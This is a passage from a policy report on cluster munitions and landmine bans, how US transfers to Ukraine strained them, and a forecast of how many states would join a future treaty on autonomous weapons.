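The war in Ukraine tested American restraint when both weapons had become more useful. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) reports that the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Neither country is a party to the cluster munition ban, so the transfers did not violate it.

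The mines undermined a treaty more directly, because Ukraine is a member of the Ottawa Convention, which bars it from acquiring them. Under Biden's 2022 policy, the United States had promised that outside Korea it would "not assist, encourage, or induce anyone" to do what the convention prohibits, as Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy* records. In November and December 2024 his administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines under what it called a limited exception. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, notes in its *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021, since updated) that this ended a 32-year pause in exports. Abramson wrote early in 2026 that it was unclear whether Trump had continued the deliveries.

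The United States waited more than 16 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to send cluster munitions, and nearly 33 months to send mines. Stigma may explain part of the delay. But Washington also hesitated for months over tanks and long-range missiles, which no treaty bans, so general caution about the war probably explains some of it too.

The timing also limits how much can be blamed on American policy. Hegseth signed his memo months after the five European members gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban, so it cannot have caused their decisions. The shipments to Ukraine came about four months before those decisions and may have made leaving seem less shocking, but the departing governments cited Russia, which had used mines on a far larger scale.

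### Use and production outside the bans

When Bower and his co-author wrote in 2021, Myanmar was the only government still actively using anti-personnel mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reports that by 2025 Russia was also using them extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The number of governments laying mines, which remains small, is a more reliable measure of current behaviour than casualties, because mines can kill people decades after a war.

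States outside the cluster munition ban have been less restrained. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). That is about 6 per cent of the states outside the treaty. No member is confirmed to have used them since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. According to The National, monitors could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both had also used them in Iran in 2026.

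Production of and trade in cluster munitions are growing too. Mines Action Canada lists evidence of new production in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. North Korea tested ballistic missiles with cluster warheads twice in April 2026, and Russia has fired North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International.

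UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) says that only ten countries, none of them members of the treaty, had used cluster munitions in the previous 15 years. The treaty didn't produce all of this difference between members and outsiders, because states that expected to fight a major war had more reason to stay out. Most outsiders didn't use cluster munitions either, and many of those had no war in which to use them.

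Campaigners see evidence of a wider stigma in statements by some states outside the treaty. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) notes that two of them, Israel and Cambodia, protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them. But a government can condemn an enemy's weapon without giving anything up. In September 2025, the same month the Monitor published this example, Israel signed its contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

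*The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejects the idea of influencing outsiders by example. It argues that the treaty expects responsible countries to reduce their own security to persuade irresponsible ones to join. The behavior of Russia and Myanmar supports this criticism, since neither seems to have been much influenced by the example of the treaty's roughly 160 members. Bower's evidence concerns a government that had to answer to voters, senators and allies. Stigma may therefore mainly restrain the states that were already the most careful.

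In the security view's formula, stigma adds to *b*, the gain from goodwill. A small *b* was enough to keep American mines in storage while the army had little use for them, but not once Ukraine needed them and the Pentagon had begun to prepare for war against a large army. Bower is probably right that the ban influenced states outside it, but that influence weakened as mines became more useful.

### Whether stigma could work on hidden autonomy

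Critics can't shame a government for using a weapon unless they can show that the government used it. Cluster munitions leave casings and unexploded submunitions, which investigators used to identify North Korean ones in Ukraine. An autonomous drone leaves no comparable trace of who or what chose the target, so the government that used it can say that an operator approved the attack.

A major power that stays out of a treaty can also dispute what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that the term has no agreed definition. The definition from September 2026 may help a little, but states can still argue about whether a particular drone fits it.

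Stigma could even encourage governments to pretend that people control their weapons more than they do. Suppose software proposes 30 targets a minute and an operator presses a button to approve each one. The government can truthfully say that a person approved every attack, although that person had only two seconds to look at each target. Governments can't make the same claim about mines, because nobody approves each explosion.

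Some evidence does come out. Soldiers talk, files leak, and engineers can examine the software on a captured drone if its owner has not encrypted or erased it. If such evidence linked a massacre to a weapon with no operator, campaigners could use it as they used evidence from field hospitals against mines. But it might take years to appear, and it would be more likely to come from the army of a country with a free press than from Russia's.

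Stigma is most likely to restrain governments and companies outside a treaty in what they do openly, such as selling weapons and setting official policy. Much of Bower's evidence comes from budgets, export records and published policies, which also exist for autonomous weapons. An exporter has to tell customers what its product can do, and a buyer worried about criticism may ask for a version that requires human approval. Stigma would probably restrain states very little on the battlefield, where jamming makes autonomy most valuable and hardest to prove.

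## Who would join a treaty on autonomous weapons: a forecast

Most governments that support a weapons treaty eventually join it, but many take more than five years, and the proportion varies widely across the Arms Trade Treaty and the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

### How often supporters became members

| Treaty (year it opened) | Early supporters | Signatures | Members after one year | After five years | After ten years | Late 2026 |
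|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban (1997) | 156 | 133 | 45 (ten months) | 130 | 156 | 160 |
| Cluster munition ban (2008) | 107 | 108 | 25 | 84 | 104 | 112 |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | 154 | 130 | 40 | 95 | 113 | 116 |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | 122 | 97 | 15 | 66 | – | 75 |

Most of the membership figures could be off by two or three states. In the table, early supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban are the states that voted for the finished text. For the cluster munitions treaty, they are the states that negotiated in Dublin. Governments adopted the mine ban without a vote, so its early supporters are the states that voted for a December 1996 General Assembly resolution urging states to pursue a ban. That resolution passed by 156 votes to 0 with 10 abstentions and, like the recent resolutions on autonomous weapons, was not binding.

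The mine ban had the fastest start. The Arms Control Association's *The Road to 40* lists the 45 states that had joined by 30 September 1998, beginning with Canada, Ireland and Mauritius on the opening day. Seventeen were in Europe (including Britain, France and Germany), 12 in Africa, 10 in the Americas and 6 in Asia or the Pacific.

| Treaty | Signatories that ratified | Members after five years as a share of early supporters |
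|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | 133 of 133 (100%) | 83% |
| Cluster munition ban | 96 of 108 (89%) | 79% |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 104 of 130 (80%) | 62% |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 71 of 97 (73%) | 54% |

The last column is only a rough measure, because some members were not early supporters. The signatories column favours older treaties, which have had more time to collect ratifications. The Marshall Islands, the last signatory of the mine ban to ratify it, took 27 years to do so. Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty.

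Age can't explain the difference in the five-year figures, though. Part of it comes from who counts as a supporter. The states in Dublin had already endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban, whereas any UN member could vote for the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States voted for it but never ratified it.

The treaties also require different things of their members. A member of the Arms Trade Treaty needs export laws and officials to apply them, which many small states lacked. The mine ban offered mined countries help with clearance, so poor states had something to gain by joining quickly. Most supporters of the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional treaty. Ratifying the new ban changed little for them and annoyed the nuclear powers.

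The CCW's protocols have gained members slowly even when no state objected to the text. About 50 states had joined the blinding laser protocol five years after its adoption, and the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war gained members at about the same pace. The United States helped shape the laser protocol but ratified it only in 2009.

### The routes open after November 2026

The expert group could draft a binding **CCW protocol** by the end of 2028, and the CCW's members could adopt it by consensus. It would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it. Jurist reported that Switzerland defended the November mandate by arguing that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules before the new talks began.

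Supporters had proposed more demanding timetables. Løvold reported that the seven states led by Austria and Brazil asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, and that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Lack of agreement is a bigger obstacle than lack of time, since Russia and the United States would both have to change their minds. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's observation that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The 2003 protocol is a partial exception, but it mainly concerns clearing up after a war. A binding protocol by the end of 2028 has perhaps a 5% chance.

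A majority of the UN General Assembly could order negotiations on a treaty, as it did for nuclear weapons in December 2016. Negotiators finished that treaty seven months later. No state would have a veto unless the Assembly chose to work by consensus.

Opponents have resisted this route for years. In 2024, the Assembly arranged its first talks on autonomous weapons. It limited them to two days after "a concerted push" by states that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. Since the Review Conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has urged frustrated states to go "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He seems to have meant the General Assembly, although he did not name it.

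**A treaty made by willing states.** One or more governments could invite the others to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. In his view, a new Oslo process depends on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce anything and, if they don't, whether the majority is willing to move. Løvold thinks serious states must look elsewhere now.

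Human Rights Watch (2022) argued four years earlier that talks in the CCW had gone as far as they could. It wanted a new process that would make every decision by majority vote, set a clear deadline and admit a wide range of states and organisations. Either the UN General Assembly or a conference of willing states could meet those conditions.

Governments have been more cautious than campaigners, and none appears to have offered to host such a conference. According to Automated Decision Research, the joint statement that Brazil delivered for 42 countries in September 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Some of them may not want to negotiate anywhere else. Pakistan told the Review Conference that the convention's credibility depended on the conference's decision, but in a forum without India, Pakistan would lose its main reason for wanting a treaty. Many governments will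 probably use the expert group's two years as a reason to wait, so negotiations outside the CCW are more likely to start in 2029 than in 2027.

### Early joiners

A state is likely to join early if it has no dangerous neighbour, makes no autonomous weapons and does not plan its defence around American forces. It is even more likely to do so if most of its region already supports a treaty. Democracy matters less than it did for the landmine treaty, so one-party states such as Cuba could also join early.

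Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama fit this description. Ireland, Austria and Mexico were also among the first 45 members of the mine ban. Small Caribbean and Pacific states would give up nothing by joining, so they belong in this group if their parliaments have time for the treaty. Belgium was an early member of the mine ban too, but it would probably wait for legal advice on operations with American forces.

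### Late joiners

Most African supporters of a treaty would probably join late, because a small foreign ministry may have dozens of other treaties to process. These states have no autonomous weapons to protect, and their regional group has spoken in favour of negotiations. The Arms Control Association notes that members of the mine ban come overwhelmingly from Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and that only about half the states of the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific had joined. A new treaty would probably start with low membership in the same regions.

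Brazil belongs with the late joiners despite leading the campaign for a treaty. It signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but ratified it only in 2018. It signed the nuclear weapons ban on the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it by the end of 2025. The Philippines, which co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, took more than eight years to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty. Its dispute with China or its alliance with the United States could also slow it down.

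Norway, Germany and the Netherlands could join late if the text protected joint operations. Their governments accept the idea of new rules, and none of them faces a Russian army massed along a long border.

### States that would vote yes but not ratify

Finland is the best example of a state that might vote for a treaty and stay outside it. Creutz (2026) reports in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that Finland and the other Nordic countries were among the 42 states that declared a "need for urgent action" in September 2025. Two months earlier, Finland had given notice that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. A government can sincerely want rules that apply to every state and still refuse to join a treaty while Russia stays out of it.

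Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine have the same reason to hold back. South Korea faces a threat from North Korea and has a sentry gun industry. Japan depends heavily on American protection and has China as a neighbour. Britain and France have less reason to fear invasion, but both have large arms industries and expect to fight beside the United States. Pakistan would probably vote for a treaty but not join until India did.

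Many states in this group have no such motive. They are simply slow, or have never said what they think.

### Refusers

Russia, the United States, Israel, India, North Korea and Belarus would stay out of any treaty with substantial prohibitions. Belarus follows Russia, and the other five make or expect to need weapons that a treaty might restrict. Iran and Türkiye would probably refuse too, because drones are central to their armies and exports. China would also refuse a strict treaty, but it could accept a narrow one of its own.

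A CCW protocol would change which states are in each group. Russia and the United States would have to agree to the text, so it would be weak. Britain, France, Germany and Japan could then join early, because they would give up little and their lawyers routinely deal with CCW protocols. Russia, the United States, China and India would vote yes instead of refusing, and might ratify many years later. Some African and Pacific states that would join a stronger treaty are not in the CCW.

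### From groups to a number

The group sizes and percentages below are this report's own estimates. They are based on 197 possible members of a treaty made outside the CCW: the 193 UN members, the Cook Islands, the Holy See, Niue and Palestine.

| Group | Share inside after five years | CCW protocol | General Assembly treaty | Willing states' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 80–95% | 30 | 40 | 45 |
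| Late joiners | 35–60% | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Vote yes, don't ratify | 0–10% | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Refusers | 0% | 8 | 22 | 27 |
| All states | – | 128 | 197 | 197 |
| Estimated members | – | 42–63 | 60–92 | 59–88 |

The General Assembly column starts from the 130 states that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporters of binding law. Ten of them, such as Pakistan, would probably not ratify, which leaves 120. Forty of those could plausibly join early, because the Arms Trade Treaty had about that many members after a year and the mine ban had slightly more. The other 80 would join late. Edwards reported that about a dozen states openly oppose binding law. Another ten or so would probably also refuse to join. The remaining 45 states, plus the ten supporters unlikely to ratify, make up the group that votes yes without ratifying.

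Past treaties also suggest how many late joiners would have joined by the fifth year. The Arms Trade Treaty grew from 40 members to 95 between its first and fifth years, so 55 of the 114 remaining early supporters joined, or 48 per cent. For the nuclear ban the figure was 51 of 107, also 48 per cent. Both calculations treat every member as an early supporter. The range of 35 to 60 per cent is centred on that result. It may be slightly pessimistic, because the states least likely to ratify are already in another group. But autonomous weapons are gaining military value, whereas mines were not, and that may make states less willing to join.

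For a General Assembly treaty, the lower estimate is 40 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.35 = 60. The upper estimate is 40 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.60 + 55 × 0.10 = 91.5.

A treaty negotiated by willing states would have five more early joiners, because the governments that write a treaty want it to take effect. It would have 15 fewer late joiners, because states that missed the negotiations would feel less attached to the result. These changes nearly cancel out, so the choice between negotiating in New York or at a conference of willing states should affect the treaty's content more than its number of members.

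A simpler calculation gives a somewhat higher answer. If membership after five years were the same share of the 130 supporters as for earlier treaties, the treaty would have 70 members at the nuclear ban's rate, 80 at the Arms Trade Treaty's, 102 at the cluster munition ban's and 108 at the mine ban's. The two higher figures are probably too optimistic, because most members of the mine and cluster munition bans were giving up weapons they hardly needed, and because a statement in favour of binding law is weaker evidence that a state will join than attendance at the Dublin conference that adopted the cluster munition ban.

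A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore probably have 60 to 90 members after five years, with 75 as the best single guess. There is perhaps a one in five chance that the number would fall outside that range. Seventy-five members would match the nuclear ban treaty's total today but be far below the 130 that the mine ban treaty had after five years.

### How the text could change the number

The seven states' proposal did not specify any prohibitions, as Løvold noted, so the content of a treaty is still open. These estimates use the same percentages as before:

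| Change | States that would move | Effect on membership | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only weapons aimed at people | 15 from voting yes to joining late | +5 to +8 | 65–98 |
| Allow joint operations with non-members | 15 from voting yes to joining late, 10 from late to early | About +10 | 70–101 |
| China joins | China, plus 8 from voting yes to joining late | +4 to +5 | 64–95 |

A ban limited to weapons aimed at people would not cover the Harpy or guns that shoot down missiles, so their owners would have less reason to stay out. Much would depend on the wording, though. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", which could include a shell that attacks an occupied truck. Germany and France would object to wording that broad. Neither version would give South Korea more reason to join, because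 its sentry guns look for people.

Campaigners care about this ban more than most governments do. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November outcome for delaying the ban, but few governments had asked for it in their 2024 replies to the UN. If negotiators dropped every rule on other autonomous weapons to get the ban, some of the treaty's strongest supporters might think the treaty covered too little.

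A clause on joint operations, like the one in the cluster munition ban, would probably bring in the most members. It would help hesitant allies such as Japan to join, and willing ones such as Norway and Belgium to join sooner. It would do little to persuade Poland or Estonia, which object mainly because of Russia. The clause would have less effect if it were vague about data sharing.

China's membership would matter mostly for its effect on other states. In the threshold model, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea would lose less by accepting limits if China, a rival, accepted them too. India might also reconsider, though the estimate does not include this. However, China is unlikely to accept a strict treaty. If negotiators adopted its narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon, China might join and membership might rise well above 95, but the treaty would restrict very little.

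Adding the effects in the table would count several allies more than once, because they would join in response to more than one of the changes.

### Results by 2028 that would prove the forecast wrong

No treaty will be five years old by 2028, so the early tests concern the groups and the assumptions behind the number:

- **Consent in Geneva.** If Russia and the United States accept a binding protocol that prohibits weapons they are developing, the placing of the refusers is wrong. A protocol that only restates existing law would not count.
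- **A vote to negotiate in New York.** A resolution that ordered treaty talks under majority rule should get between 110 and 140 yes votes, fewer than the 163 of October 2026. More than 155 would mean that the forecast underestimates support. Fewer than 95 would mean that many of the 130 supporters did not mean what they said.
- **Signatures.** If a treaty opens by the end of 2028, between 50 and 95 states should sign in the first few days. The mine ban got 122 signatures, the cluster munition ban 94, the Arms Trade Treaty 67 and the nuclear ban about 50. A total above 115 or below 40 would make the range of 60 to 90 members hard to defend.
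- **Russia's neighbours.** If two or more of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland call for a treaty that Russia would not join, then the threat from Russia matters less than the forecast assumes.
- **The core group.** If a conference of willing states meets and two or more of the seven states that proposed treaty talks in October 2026 stay away, there are probably far fewer than 40 early joiners.
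- **More withdrawals.** If countries far from Russia start leaving the mine or cluster munition bans, the rates from earlier treaties are out of date and 60 members may be too many to expect.
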